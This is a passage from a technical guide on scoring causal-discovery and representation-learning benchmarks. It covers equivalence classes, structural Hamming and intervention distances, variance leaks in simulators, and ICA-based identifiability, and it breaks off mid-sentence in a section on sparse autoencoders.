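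A CPDAG represents the whole class in one picture. It has the adjacencies that all members share, and it directs an edge only if every member directs it the same way. The PC algorithm, a standard method from the early 1990s, builds one as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Remove the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set of other variables, and record that set.
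3. Wherever A and B are both adjacent to C but not to each other, make C a collider if the recorded set for A and B does not contain C.
4. Direct any further edge whose other direction would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider.

In the river example, the algorithm removes the edge between X and Z and records {Y}. Because this set contains Y, Y is not a collider, so the algorithm returns X — Y — Z with both edges undirected. If the truth were X → Y ← Z, the recorded set would be empty and the algorithm would direct both edges. The procedure assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones. It also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph rather than, for example, from two influences that happen to cancel out.

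### Counting wrong edges

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) between two graphs is the number of pairs of variables whose edge differs. A missing, extra or reversed edge counts as one error. If the true graph is X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z has two errors, even though it fits the data equally well. SHD ranks the collider X → Y ← Z above that chain because it has only one error, even though enough data would rule the collider out.

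The lowest possible expected error, which corresponds to the score ceiling, is also above zero. If the three equivalent graphs are equally likely, guessing either chain gives errors of 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1. Guessing the fork gives an average of 2/3, because it differs from each chain by one edge. No other graph does better, because each edge has the same direction in two of the three graphs, and the fork has the more common direction for both edges.

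That minimum depends on how the generator picks graphs. Suppose it puts the variables in random order and points every edge from the earlier variable to the later one. Two of the six orders put Y first, and both give the fork. Each chain comes from only one order, so the fork is twice as likely as either chain, and guessing the fork has an expected error of 1/2.

When a benchmark compares a correct CPDAG, X — Y — Z, with the directed truth, the result can look perfect or poor depending on how undirected edges are scored, a convention that readers may not notice. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a guide to causal discovery from time series, counts one error for each undirected edge, so the correct class gets 2 errors, as many as the reversed chain. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) assumes instead that undirected edges point the right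 way, which gives 0 errors. But under that rule X — Y — Z would also get 0 errors if the truth were the collider, which is not in the class. *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) counts an undirected edge as a correct adjacency but a missed arrowhead.

Converting both graphs to CPDAGs before comparing them removes the problem. The two chains and the fork all become X — Y — Z and have no errors, while the collider has two. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) converts every method's output this way, even if the method returns a fully directed graph, and reports the SHD along with separate scores for adjacencies and arrowheads. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) lists the SHD between CPDAGs as a standard measure alongside the directed version.

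Scoring by class also helps explain failures. In *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), Olko, Gajewski and colleagues tested four neural-network methods on graphs with ten variables and found average CPDAG errors between 16.9 and 20.9. The score ignores differences between equivalent graphs, so these errors must have another cause. To find it, they built a deliberately slow method for graphs of five variables, which trained separate networks for every possible set of parents and scored every possible graph. With 8,000 samples, it still got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average and recovered the right class for only 35 of 90 datasets. Datasets with weaker dependences tended to need more samples. Enough data would in principle determine the class, but 8,000 samples were often too few.

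The CPDAG distance also has a weakness, because one mistake can change many edges. Suppose the truth is A → C ← B, followed by a chain of ten arrows leading away from C. The collider fixes the direction of every edge downstream, so the CPDAG directs all 12 edges. If a method reverses only the edge between B and C, the collider disappears and every edge in its CPDAG is undirected. The directed SHD is 1, but the SHD between CPDAGs is 12.

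### Scoring what the graph is for

People often want a causal graph so they can predict the effect of an intervention, such as a dam that sets the level of the river. The number of wrong edges is a poor guide to how well a graph predicts such effects, so *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposes counting wrong predictions instead.

To predict the effect of T on an outcome, one usually has to *adjust* for other variables, which means comparing cases in which those variables have the same values. If C is a suitable set of variables, the distribution of the outcome y after setting T to t is

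p(y | do(t)) = Σ_c p(y | t, c) p(c).

The parents of T, the variables with arrows into it, are always a suitable set unless the outcome is one of them, in which case T has no effect on the outcome. The *structural intervention distance* (SID) uses the parents from the recovered graph and counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the resulting formula can be wrong under the true graph.

Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables in which X₁ influences X₂, and both influence Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. Adding an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ and reversing the arrow between X₁ and X₂ each produce an SHD of 1. The extra arrow has an SID of 0, because adjusting for an unnecessary parent still gives the correct effects here. The reversed arrow has an SID of 8, because it leads to wrong predictions of the effects of X₁ and X₂ on each other and on all three outcomes.

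The SID is zero whenever the recovered graph contains every true arrow, however many false ones it adds. A method could therefore score perfectly by joining every pair of variables, as long as it got their order right. The extra arrows would still cause problems in practice, because adjusting for many irrelevant variables makes effects harder to estimate from limited data.

*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) generalises the SID. An *adjustment identification distance* (AID) combines a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for with a check of whether the resulting formula is correct in the true graph. If the rule is to adjust for the parents of T, the AID equals the SID for directed graphs. Another version adjusts for all *ancestors* of T, its direct and indirect causes, and is zero exactly when every causal order allowed by the recovered graph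 is also allowed by the true one. A third adjusts for the set of variables that gives the most precise estimates.

The choice of rule can change the score greatly. Suppose ten variables have a fixed order, and in the true graph each one influences all later ones. If a method returns only the chain from the first to the last, the parent version counts 64 errors out of a possible 90, while the ancestor version counts none because the order is right. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) reports the ancestor version alongside the SHD.

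For CPDAGs, Henckel and colleagues add a third possible answer, "not identifiable". The effect of T on an outcome is not identifiable from a CPDAG if some path that could lead from T to the outcome starts with an undirected edge. When the recovered CPDAG gives this answer, it counts as correct if the true CPDAG gives it too.

Wahl and Runge instead score independences. For each pair of variables that are not adjacent in the recovered graph, their *separation distance* checks whether a set chosen to separate them there also separates them in the true graph. A graph that joins every pair has no pairs to check, so its distance would be zero whatever the true graph is. Averaging the distance in both directions fixes this, and Wahl and Runge prove that the average is zero exactly when the graphs are Markov equivalent.

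The table below shows the number of errors under each definition in the river example, where the true graph is X → Y → Z. The last column uses the parents of X and Z to separate them.

| Recovered graph | SHD, directed | SHD, CPDAGs | SID | AID, CPDAGs | Wrong separations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
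| X → Y ← Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The SID between directed graphs penalizes the reversed chain even more than the SHD does, because all six predicted effects are wrong. Those errors would matter to anyone who acted on the graph, but a method with only observational data could have avoided them only by luck. Between CPDAGs, the collider gets the maximum of six errors, because its CPDAG determines every effect and the true graph's CPDAG determines none.

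An AID of zero between two CPDAGs doesn't mean that they are the same. Wahl and Runge describe two chains that order the same variables differently and share no edges. The chains A → B → C → D and B → D → A → C are an example. Both CPDAGs are entirely undirected, so neither determines any effect, and the AID between them is zero. Yet the parent AID between the directed chains is not zero, and the SHD between the CPDAGs is 6. A method could therefore get a perfect AID score for recovering a class in which every adjacency is wrong.

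Henckel and colleagues defend this behaviour because someone using either CPDAG would correctly conclude that no effect is identifiable. That defence is reasonable if the benchmark tests how well effects can be estimated from the available data. If it tests graph recovery, the AID needs to be paired with a metric that detects wrong adjacencies, such as the separation distance or the SHD between CPDAGs.

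### Experiments and noise assumptions shrink the class

Which graphs count as equivalent depends on the evidence, so a benchmark that provides more evidence should use a smaller equivalence class. Suppose the data include an experiment that changes X. If Y responds, the arrow must run from X to Y, and only X → Y → Z remains. If Y doesn't respond, the fork and the reversed chain remain. This experiment lowers the minimum expected SHD from 2/3 to 1/3, because a method still has to guess the direction of one edge in two cases out of three. An experiment on Y would identify the graph, since X and Z both respond in the fork, only Z responds in X → Y → Z, and only X responds in the reversed chain.

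*Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats an experiment as an extra variable with an arrow into whatever it changes. An experiment E on X therefore adds the arrow E → X. If the arrow between X and Y points into X, then E → X ← Y is an unshielded collider, which the ordinary rule can detect. If it points into Y, there is no collider. The graphs that remain indistinguishable form an *interventional equivalence class*, and an *interventional CPDAG* directs the edges on which they all agree. If the experiment on X shows no response, the interventional CPDAG is X ← Y — Z.

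A benchmark with interventional data should compare interventional CPDAGs. Comparing ordinary CPDAGs would give full marks to X ← Y ← Z even when the experiment has ruled it out, while the directed SHD would penalize methods for edges whose direction the experiment leaves open. Chen and colleagues scored their method, TICL, by interventional CPDAG on 14 graphs from a public repository, some with more than 100 variables. TICL had the best average rank on all three of their measures, but the measures did not always rank methods the same way. On a graph called Mildew, TICL had fewer wrong edges than an older method, GIES (an SHD of 29 versus 116), but more wrong predictions about interventions (a SID of 239 versus 81).

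Assumptions about noise can narrow the set of graphs that fit the data equally well, without any experiment. Suppose each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. If the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, the data determine only the Markov equivalence class. If the noise is non-Gaussian, or Gaussian with the same variance for every variable, the data determine the whole directed graph.

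To see how equal variances help, let X be pure noise, Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, where each noise term has variance 1. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 3. The reversed chain can produce exactly the same data only if its noise variances are 3 for Z, 2/3 for Y and 1/2 for X. The fork would need 2 for Y, 1/2 for X and 1 for Z. If we know that the noise variances are equal, only the planted graph remains.

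That knowledge is fragile, because recording the river's level in feet instead of metres would change its noise variance but not the causes. If a benchmark states the assumption and its data satisfy it, the directed SHD is a fair score for methods that use the assumption. A method that relies only on conditional independences should still be scored by equivalence class, because otherwise the comparison would mix how well a method works with how much it assumes.

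### How a simulator can leak the answer

A simulator's design can also accidentally make the graph easier to identify. In the example above, the variances 1, 2 and 3 follow the causal order, so sorting the variables by variance recovers that order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that widely used benchmarks had this flaw.

*Varsortability* is the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means variance always rises along the causal order, and 0.5 means variance carries no overall information about that order. Variance tends to accumulate along the causal order because each variable receives some from its causes and adds its own noise. Common simulators strengthen this effect by drawing weights uniformly between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Two-thirds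 of these weights are larger than 1 and so amplify the variance passed from cause to effect.

Reisach and colleagues followed the set-up of earlier studies. They generated random graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables, drew 1,000 samples from each, and repeated every setting ten times. They used exponential, Gaussian and Gumbel noise, with standard deviations either fixed at 1 or drawn between 0.5 and 2. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every setting.

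A simple baseline called *sortnregress* sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, using a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero. The non-zero weights become arrows. This baseline matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for a graph by continuous optimisation. It did so whether the score compared directed graphs or equivalence classes, so scoring by class does not protect against this kind of leak.

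When Reisach and colleagues *standardised* the data by rescaling every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse. Sortnregress did no better than a random ordering, as expected. On a real protein dataset, varsortability was only 0.57, so success on the simulated data was weak evidence of performance there.

Variance also leaked information about the causal order in non-linear simulations. Reisach and colleagues sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each one to every later one. They scored the resulting graphs by structural intervention distance (SID), which doesn't penalise extra arrows if the order is right.

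| Type of random graph | Average varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, sparse | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi, dense | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free, sparse | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free, dense | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

(Erdős–Rényi graphs place edges at random, while scale-free graphs have a few highly connected variables.)

Standardising the data only partly fixes this. In the river example, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z, and rescaling doesn't change correlations. They rise along the causal order because the inherited variance grows while the noise stays the same size. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) proved a result for graphs that have no loops even when we ignore the arrows. If all weights are larger than 1 in absolute value and the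 noise variances are equal, standardised data determine the direction of all but at most one edge in each connected undirected part of the CPDAG. For X — Y — Z, this rules out the reversed chain but not the fork. A method that uses the simulator's rule for choosing weights can therefore score above the ceiling implied by the Markov equivalence class.

Ormaniec and colleagues proposed standardising each variable during the simulation, before computing the variables it influences. In the example, both correlations are then 0.71, whichever of the three equivalent graphs generated the data. They proved that with Gaussian noise of equal variance, this removes the leak for all graphs without loops (in the same sense as before), but not for every graph with them. In tests on sparser graphs, a baseline that sorted variables by how well the others predict them lost its advantage. AVICI, a neural network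 trained on conventionally simulated graphs, also did worse on the new data, which suggests that it had learned to use the leak. But NOTEARS did better than on data standardised in the usual way, so some of its earlier drop came from the distorted noise, not only from the loss of the variance clue.

Later work found that repairs can leave new patterns in the data. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) introduced a simulator in which predictability reveals less about the causal order than in two alternatives. But *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) found that variance in that simulator's data tends to fall strongly along the causal order, so sorting variables from highest to lowest variance would tend to recover that order. It also found that Ormaniec and colleagues' method leaves a reversed pattern of predictability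 in denser graphs.

Herman and colleagues argue that real data should show a mild version of that reversed pattern, so a benchmark need not remove every trace of order. They propose drawing weights and noise so that the results don't depend on units, a variable's position in the graph doesn't affect the strength of its causes, and influences can be arbitrarily strong or weak. There is little evidence about real systems. The two real time-series datasets they cite, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device, show opposite extremes of varsortability.

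The choice of baseline matters because no simulator is clearly free of leaks. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares its method with random CPDAGs that have a similar number of edges, and reports how often the random graphs score at least as well. This shows whether a method beats guessing, but a method that merely sorts variables by variance would beat guessing too. Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting varsortability and including sortnregress or plain variance sorting in every benchmark, to show how much of a method's score could come from the leak alone.

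## How should recovered factors be scored when rotations fit equally well?

In the causal benchmarks, a method is given every variable and has to find the arrows between them, but in another family of benchmarks the variables themselves are hidden. The designer generates data from chosen *latent factors*, such as an object's position and colour, and the method has to recover these factors from the data alone. For each data point, the method returns a list of numbers called *codes*, each of which ideally tracks one factor.

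Even when the data are a linear mixture of the factors, x = Az, every invertible matrix R gives another description of the same data (see the opening section). Designers usually narrow the choice by assuming the factors are independent. Whether that is enough depends on the shape of the factors' distributions.

### Gaussian factors can rotate freely

Suppose there are two independent factors, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. (Fixing the variance loses nothing, because A can absorb any change of scale.) Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many points is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Turning it by 45 degrees gives two new factors,

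u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. If we turn the columns of A to compensate, the data don't change at all.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the problem by counting. Means and covariances completely describe the distribution of Gaussian data. Ten variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but a ten-by-ten mixing matrix has 100 entries. That leaves 45 numbers undetermined, exactly as many as are needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

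### Other distributions reveal the axes

Now suppose the two factors are uniform, so the points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because u₂ has to be 0 when u₁ is at its largest. Only the original axes give independent factors.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this difference to find the axes. It first transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation unknown. It then searches for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

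One measure of this is *excess kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if the squares of the weights wⱼ sum to 1, a mixture of independent standardised factors has excess kurtosis

w₁⁴ kurt(z₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(z₂) + …

At 45 degrees each weight w is 1/√2, so w⁴ is 1/4 and the mixture of two uniform factors has an excess kurtosis of −0.6. It reaches −1.2 only along the original axes. For Gaussian factors, excess kurtosis is 0 in every direction, so a search cannot use it to identify the original axes.

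Some non-Gaussian variables also have zero excess kurtosis, but the underlying theorem doesn't depend on kurtosis. As *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes, Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA recovers the factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. If two of three factors are Gaussian, those two can rotate only into each other, so the data determine the third factor up to scale but only the plane spanned by the other two.

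This result also explains why non-Gaussian noise identified a linear causal graph in the previous section. Each variable in such a graph is a weighted sum of independent noise terms, so ICA can recover those terms up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that only one assignment of noise terms to variables is consistent with a graph that has no cycles, which determines the order.

### Nonlinear mixing restores the ambiguity

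If the data are x = f(z), where f can be any smooth invertible function, non-Gaussian factors no longer help, because a suitable function of a single factor can make its distribution Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a construction that makes each factor Gaussian, rotates the factors, and transforms them back to the original distributions. For example, two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have values (0.84, 0.50) at one data point. The corresponding Gaussian values are about (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, −0.71), and transforming back gives (0.76, 0.24). Over the whole dataset, the new factors are independent and uniform like the old ones, but each new factor mixes both old ones.

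An older construction by Darmois shows that independence then rules out very little. Given any variable x₁, we can replace x₂ with its percentile rank among all points with the same x₁. The rank is uniform whatever the value of x₁, so the two are independent. We could have started from almost any function of the data instead of x₁, so almost any function can serve as an independent factor.

Extra structure in the data can resolve the ambiguity between rotations. If each factor is a time series with its own dependence over time, the present value of one factor must also be independent of later values of another, which adds many constraints. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, under technical conditions, such data determine each factor up to an increasing or decreasing function. A benchmark can also use factors whose variances change between known segments of the data, although in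 the simplest such models only the square of each factor is identifiable.

### Three classes and three metrics

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three classes of transformation that identifiability theorems commonly leave undetermined. In the table, the matrix P reorders the factors, the diagonal matrix D rescales them, and A is any invertible matrix.

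| Class | Recovered codes | Example for (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | PDz | (−3z₂, 2z₁) |
| Affine | Az + b | (z₁ + z₂, z₂ − z₁ + 5) |
| Separate nonlinear changes | An invertible function of each factor, in any order | (z₂³, tanh z₁) |

Both of the other classes contain the first. An affine map can mix factors but can't transform them nonlinearly, while separate nonlinear changes transform each factor without mixing it with the others.

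Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and the related field of causal representation learning. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used DCI.

For latent factors, the MCC matches codes with factors one-to-one, as it does for directions, but compares them by their absolute correlation across data points. With ordinary correlation, codes get a full score if they match the factors up to permutation and rescaling. Rank correlation compares only the order of values, so codes also get a full score when individual factors undergo order-preserving nonlinear changes, such as z₂ becoming z₂³.

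*R²* is the share of each factor's variance that a linear regression on all the codes explains, averaged over factors. Since a linear regression can undo any invertible affine map, R² measures how well the codes recover the factors up to such a map.

*DCI* is a framework with three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. For the disentanglement score, one trains a model to predict each factor from the codes and records how important each code was for each prediction. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of code i's importance that goes to factor j, and d the number of factors. The score for code i is

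Dᵢ = 1 + (pᵢ₁ log pᵢ₁ + … + pᵢ_d log pᵢ_d)/log d,

which is 1 if the code helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score averages these values, giving more weight to more important codes. Like MCC, it targets permutation and rescaling, and it tolerates separate nonlinear changes if the prediction model is flexible enough.

A metric can also penalize a method for differences that the data cannot resolve. For example, when the data determine only the square of each factor, a method that recovers those squares perfectly would still have an MCC of about 0 if the factors are symmetric around zero, because such a factor is uncorrelated with its own square.

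### One rotation, three verdicts

Suppose a method returns u₁ and u₂ from the 45-degree rotation instead of the true factors.

- The correlation between z₁ and u₁ is 1/√2, and every other pair has the same absolute correlation. However we match them, the MCC is about 0.71.
- Since z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, a linear regression recovers both factors perfectly, and R² is 1.
- Each code is equally important for both factors, so the DCI disentanglement score is 0.

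If the factors are Gaussian, R² is the right score, because the data can't distinguish z from u. If they are uniform and the mixing is linear, ICA could have found the axes, so the lower scores reflect a real failure.

For two Gaussian factors rotated by an angle θ, the MCC is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, so 45 degrees is the worst case. If the designer draws the rotation uniformly at random, the best possible average is 2√2/π, or about 0.90, and any two perpendicular axes achieve it. A method that averages 0.90 has therefore learned nothing about the axes, though the score might look like a near success. With more factors the average is lower, because a random rotation spreads each code over more of them.

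### When the metric itself misleads

Even a metric that matches the promised class can give a misleading score. Joshi and colleagues tested metrics on factors drawn from known distributions and computed the codes with a chosen formula, so they knew in advance which score each metric should give. They trained no encoders (the networks that turn data into codes), so that they could separate faults in the metrics from faults in training. Most tests used 1,000 samples and five factors, with scores averaged over five random seeds.

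They first varied the correlation between factors while keeping the formula for the codes fixed. Let two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the codes be z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1. The covariance of z₁ with the first code is 1 + ερ, and the code's variance is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The MCC is therefore

(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, this correlation is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, although the codes mix the factors in the same way. As ρ approaches 1, the factors become nearly identical, so any weighted sum of them is nearly proportional to each factor, unless the weights cancel. In tests with randomly drawn mixing matrices, the MCC of mixed codes also rose towards that of perfect codes, reaching 0.97.

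Correlation can also lower the MCC. In the 45-degree rotation, the weights in u₂ cancel, and the MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. R² remained reliable in these tests because correlation doesn't stop a regression from undoing the mixing. The disentanglement score was close to zero for almost any mixing, which made it hard to tell codes that contained all the information from codes that contained none.

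The second test removed factors. When the codes tracked only one of ten independent factors, R² correctly fell to about 0.1, but the MCC was still 1 because it averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that the disentanglement score also tends to 1 with enough data. No code is important for predicting a missing factor, so that factor gets no weight. (In one of their experiments the score declined anyway, possibly because a model trained on limited data assigns some importance by chance.) MCC is easy to repair by counting every unmatched factor as zero, which would make it 0.1 in this example.

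But a missing factor isn't always a loss. If z₂ = z₁³, codes that omit z₂ still contain all the information, and both R² and the disentanglement score stayed near 1 in that case. If one factor depends on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, no metric recognised that omitting it was harmless. (Whether voltage belongs on the list of true factors at all is a separate question.)

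A third group of tests used more codes than factors. Suppose the codes include sin z and cos z for each factor z, which determine the angle z only together. The MCC, which allows one code per factor, was about 0.85 with two codes per factor and 0.65 with ten, while the disentanglement score stayed near 1. When the codes were dense linear mixtures of all factors, the disentanglement score was misleading instead. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the codes were just as mixed. This is probably because some mixtures in a large random set happen to lie close to a single factor, and the prediction model relies on those.

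### How random codes earn a score

The last test used codes that were pure noise. Their true correlation with every factor is 0, but in a sample of n data points the measured correlation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The MCC picks the best match for each factor from m codes, and the largest of m such chance correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n).

More codes give more chances of a lucky match, and fewer samples make each lucky match larger. With ten codes, the formula gives 0.21 for 100 samples and 0.48 for 20 samples. R² stayed near 0 in this test because Joshi and colleagues computed it on held-out data, where chance patterns from the training data don't help.

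Joshi and colleagues usefully warn that MCC is unreliable when there is more than one code for every ten samples, but this ratio alone doesn't determine how high MCC can be by chance. A language model with 4,096 activations per layer, tested on 500 samples, has about eight codes per sample, yet the formula gives a chance score of only 0.18. With ten codes and 20 samples, the ratio is far lower but the chance score is far higher. The paper's measured scores are also much higher than the formula predicts, with an MCC of 0.83 for noise where the formula gives 0.48. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to small-sample effects, but these seem too weak to explain it. Instead of relying on the formula, a benchmark designer can measure the chance score by running random codes through the same scoring program.

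No metric passed all four tests in Joshi and colleagues' study. R² came closest, but it can't show whether a method has found the individual factors. Because they constructed every encoder by hand, their results show that these failures can happen but not how often they affect trained models.

### Removing a rotation after training

Trained networks often leave a rotation undetermined even when the factors are not Gaussian. An *autoencoder* is a network with an encoder that turns each input into codes and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. If we rotate the codes and let the decoder undo the rotation, the reconstruction is just as good.

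Nelson and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the codes of any two optimally trained copies of a network agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, apart from a small error. The assumptions are that all such copies give the same outputs and that the part of the network after the codes nearly preserves distances. Applying ICA to each copy's codes separately should then remove the rotation, so that the codes agree up to order and sign.

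In practice, for the two copies of Pythia-160M in the opening section, ICA closed 25% of the gap between the mismatch with reordering alone and that with the best rotation and scaling. For a pair of *masked autoencoders*, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, it closed 59%. ICA had the harder task because it used only one network at a time, while the best rotation was fitted to both.

Agreement between copies implies recovery of the true factors only under further assumptions:

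- The factors are independent and non-Gaussian.
- The process that turns factors into data is smooth, invertible and nearly preserves distances.
- The decoder also nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with a white square that moves across a black image. A small step to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances between images match distances between positions. If the square can also grow, the same step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the match is only approximate.

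They then tested the recipe on four image datasets with known factors. Their measure of *modularity*, which is high if each code contains information about only one factor, rose from 0.39 for a plain autoencoder to 0.65 after ICA. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. *Explicitness*, which measures how completely the codes capture the factors, rose from 0.76 to 0.83. These are best-case numbers, since they followed an earlier protocol that uses the true factors to choose training settings. Modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D, a set of simple synthetic scenes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm.

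Another experiment used microscope images of cells, for which nobody knows the true factors. A classifier used a network's codes to predict whether researchers had altered a given gene, and was tested on images from batches it had not seen. For all six genes, it did better after ICA than after a random rotation (for MTOR, an AUROC of 0.705 versus 0.679). A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so the gain must come from the choice of axes. This is evidence that the ICA axes are useful for the task, but they could be useful without matching the biological factors one-to-one.

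### Choosing a metric

The designer should first identify the class of solutions that the data and assumptions guarantee, because one added assumption can change it. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. Its method models the difference between a language model's activations for the two texts. If the activations represent concepts linearly and some mild conditions hold, reconstructing this difference accurately determines the changes in concepts up to an invertible linear map, so R² is the right metric at that stage.

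The class shrinks to permutation and rescaling if the method must also explain each difference with as few concepts as possible, and if the pairs vary enough in which concepts change. This works because mixing makes a sparse list less sparse. For example, rotating (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives two non-zero entries instead of one. MCC is a fair test of a method that includes this sparsity requirement.

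A single paper may need both metrics. In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use MCC on data for which their theory guarantees recovery of each factor separately. They align the codes with the factors and report R² on data for which it guarantees only approximate recovery of the factors as a group. Reporting both scores can also help diagnose a failure. A high R² with a low MCC means the codes contain the factors but mix them, while a low R² means information is missing or the codes distort it in ways a linear regression can't undo.

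Neither number is meaningful without a baseline. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend scoring random codes, with the number of codes, factors and samples unchanged, to show how much of an MCC could be due to chance. The designer can also test whether a method has found the right axes by applying random rotations to its codes and recomputing the MCC. With two uncorrelated factors of equal variance, codes that are correct up to a rotation have an average MCC of 0.90 after random rotation, so an original score of 0.92 would be weak evidence that the method had separated the factors.

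## Do a network's activations determine its features?

The ambiguity described in the previous section also affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because many dictionaries can produce the same activations. Independent component analysis can't resolve this ambiguity because it finds at most as many factors as there are dimensions, while an SAE may have 4,096 directions in a 768-dimensional space. SAEs instead rely on the assumption of sparsity, which is that each activation vector is a weighted sum of only a few directions from the dictionary. Under some conditions, this assumption determines both the directions and their weights. Real networks may not meet those conditions, so researchers also train SAEs repeatedly on the same activations and check whether the results agree.

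### How sparsity fixes the directions

Suppose a dictionary contains three directions, a, b and c, in three-dimensional space, and every data point is a mixture of exactly two of them. Each pair of directions defines a plane, so the points lie in three planes, which we can find with enough data. The a-b plane and the a-c plane cross along the line of a, and the other two crossings give the lines of b and c. If we rotated the dictionary, most points would need all three directions, so the limit of two directions per point rules out the rotation.

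The argument depends on varied data. If a and b only appeared together, any two directions in their plane would fit equally well. If they also always appeared in equal amounts, the points would fall on a single line, and one direction halfway between a and b would fit them all. The SAE also has to reconstruct the points accurately, because a rough fit gives only the approximate location of the planes.

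The directions must also be distinct enough, and comparing them two at a time doesn't guarantee that. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and allow two active directions per point. (An SAE would normally rescale each direction to length 1, which makes no difference here.) No two of them are parallel, yet

(3, 3) = 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 1) + (1, 2).

These two codes have no active direction in common.

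In general, let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, describe the same point. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Every such code is therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Four directions in a plane cannot meet this condition for k = 2.

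When the data are noisy, directions that are almost dependent cause nearly as much trouble. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this with the *restricted isometry property*, which Candès, Romberg and Tao used in 2005 to prove that a known dictionary determines its sparse codes. In words, any sparse combination of directions has almost the same length as its list of weights. As a formula,

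(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, where ‖·‖ means length and a smaller δ is better. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, δ is 0. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6, subtracting one from the other gives a vector with squared length 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, while the weights (1, −1) have squared length 2. The ratio is 0.4, so δ is at least 0.6.

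To compare two codes, we need the property to hold for vectors with up to 2k non-zero entries. If both codes reconstruct a point to within ε, then D(z − z′) is at most 2ε long, and

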